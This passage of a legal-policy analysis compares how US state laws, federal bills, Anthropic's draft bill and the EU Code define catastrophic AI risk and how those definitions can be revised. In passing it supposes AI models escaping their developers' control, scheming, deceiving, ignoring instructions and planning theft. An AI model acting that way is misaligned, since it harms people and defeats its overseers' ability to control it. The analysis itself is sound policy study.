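|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | 1 January 2027 | The clause doesn't ask for this | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 2028 | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general | 1 January 2029 | Yes | No |
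| EU Code | AI Office | No date in the AI Act | Yes | Partly, by revising the Code |

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to study recent developments each year and recommend whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Catastrophic risk isn't among them. The department therefore has to consider whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold, but not whether catastrophic risk should include an unsupervised model burning down a warehouse district. It can still raise the subject, and Newsom's panel proposed changes to the act though no review clause required it to, but no agency has to review the definition of catastrophic risk every year.

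Widening California's list would mean amending two definitions, because the act defines catastrophic risk once for developers and again, in the Labor Code, for whistleblowers. If the legislature added manipulation only to the first definition, a safety employee could report that the company had broken its duties on manipulation, but might have no protection for reporting a dangerous manipulation capability when the company had broken no rule.

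New York's clause is broader. According to the text from the New York State Senate, from 2028 the new office's annual report must include any "recommended updates to this article", which contains the definition of catastrophic risk. Section 1429 also lets the office make rules to implement the law, an authority that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes as broad.

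The office's power to implement the statute probably does not let it change the definition. Implementing a statute means filling in its details, so the office could explain what counts as one incident or as meaningful supervision. Adding discrimination to a closed list would be a new policy decision. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in 1987, in *Boreali v. Axelrod*, when it struck down a health agency's ban on indoor smoking because the legislature had not decided to impose one.

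Another part of section 1429 may matter more. It says the office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. Morrison Foerster reads this as a power to impose such requirements, which is the more natural reading because an agency doesn't need permission just to consider something. The office could plausibly require reports of agents that escape without injuring anyone. It could also try to require companies to publish how often their models encourage suicidal users. A developer would object that the act's purpose is to deal with catastrophic risk, and would have a good chance of winning. If a requirement survived, the attorney general could probably seek penalties for ignoring it, because the act penalizes failure to publish or transmit documents required under the article.

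Illinois's annual report may also recommend changes to any part of the state's act, but not until 2029, and the act gives the agency no general power to make rules. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required the state's technology department to review definitions and standards, but it stalled on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

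The EU can revise its list without new legislation. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is general, and Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes of practice. A revised Code could therefore move discrimination back to the mandatory list, or take manipulation off it. But companies could refuse to sign it, and the Office would then have to rely on the Act itself.

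### Pressure to keep the list as it is

ARI is optimistic about amendment only in the states. Legislatures like California's pass hundreds of bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to change a law that almost everyone agrees needs changing. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, which topics a framework must address and which incidents companies must report. Its proposal doesn't extend this power to the definition of catastrophic risk, although adding topics to a framework might have some of the same effect.

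Uniformity across states is another obstacle to widening the list. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and said the three states were "beginning to create a de facto national framework", according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Identical definitions save companies work and give legislators in the next state a tested text to copy. They also make the first state to widen the list look as if it broke the standard. Kudon complained that Illinois's audits violated the principle that the three states would follow the same framework. Iwry worries that modest standards could get "locked in as the long-term norm" instead of leading to stronger ones.

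Recent history doesn't settle the matter. Illinois added an audit requirement despite the complaint, but it kept the list. New York replaced its whole definition within months of enacting it, but it did so by adopting the common text. No state has yet widened the shared definition after adopting it.

### Rival definitions since 2025

HB 286 came closest to widening the list at state level. It defined "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk. A child safety risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's own chatbot would behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The definition included self-harm and set no minimum number of victims.

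The bill also changed the ordinary list. It covered "assistance" with a CBRN weapon, without the word "expert-level", so a model's six months of coaching for the biology graduate would clearly have counted if the resulting risk was large enough. A loss of control was reportable if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt and the model had deceived no one. The Hugging Face breach would have fit that clause much more easily than California's. But the child safety duties covered only chatbots that the developer ran itself, so they would still have excluded a companion app that another company built on the same model.

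California State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as amended in 2025, provided for private organizations to certify AI models under state supervision. It required each organization to explain how it would deal with high-impact risks, including malign persuasion as well as CBRN threats, cybersecurity and model autonomy. That list is very close to the four categories OpenAI used in 2023.

Federal proposals vary more. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a testing program at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's list of dangers covers loss of control, "scheming behavior", hostile countries' use of AI as a weapon, risks to vital infrastructure, and serious damage to competition or civil liberties. This is the widest list in the American frontier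 bills described here, and the only one that might cover a nonviolent concentration of power. The department could propose a new definition of which systems the bill covers, but Congress would have to approve it.

A 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would require a framework tied to catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does. It also reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

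The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' scale of harm and most of their list, but its weapons item covers "assistance not otherwise publicly available in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This would again cover some of the help to human hackers that California removed from its list in September 2025. The act could apply if a model wrote new ransomware for a gang that directed every step, but probably not if the model only advised on which of a victim's files to steal, since that isn't help with a weapon.

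The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also treats mitigation as sufficient if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is uneven. For example, if a model speeds up drug discovery and puts thousands of people out of work, the new drugs count as a benefit but the lost jobs are left out. A narrow definition does more harm in a test like this than in a disclosure rule, because it affects the overall judgment of the model.

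Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, is narrower than any of the state laws. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk, on the scale the state laws require, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Help with a nerve agent would not be enough, nor would an unsupervised model's plan to steal $2 billion without hacking or escaping. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

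One can reasonably argue for a shorter list when the sanction is stronger, because wrongly blocking a model harms a company far more than requiring an extra assessment. But chemical weapons are a strange omission on those grounds, since nobody doubts how serious they are. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be subject to the rules it wrote. Anthropic called its proposals sensible, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

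| Text | Help with CBRN weapons | Cyber | Harms beyond the states' list | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, New York, Illinois | Expert-level | Unsupervised attacks | None | Enacted |
| Utah HB 286 | Any assistance | Unsupervised attacks | Harm to children by chatbots | Failed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Through weaponization by foreign adversaries | Through threats to infrastructure | Civil liberties, competition, scheming | Not enacted |
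| FRONTIER Act | Assistance not publicly available | Help with cyber weapons, and unsupervised attacks | None | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological only | Cyberattacks | None | Draft |

Other proposals rely less on a list of harms. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require certain developers to be able to shut down covered systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). A developer would need that ability whether its agents were stealing money or ignoring instructions. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

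President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that left a danger out of its controls would face no legal penalty under it. Self-supervision of this kind, or a shutdown switch, would also do little about a model that works exactly as its customers want while thousands of people lose their jobs.
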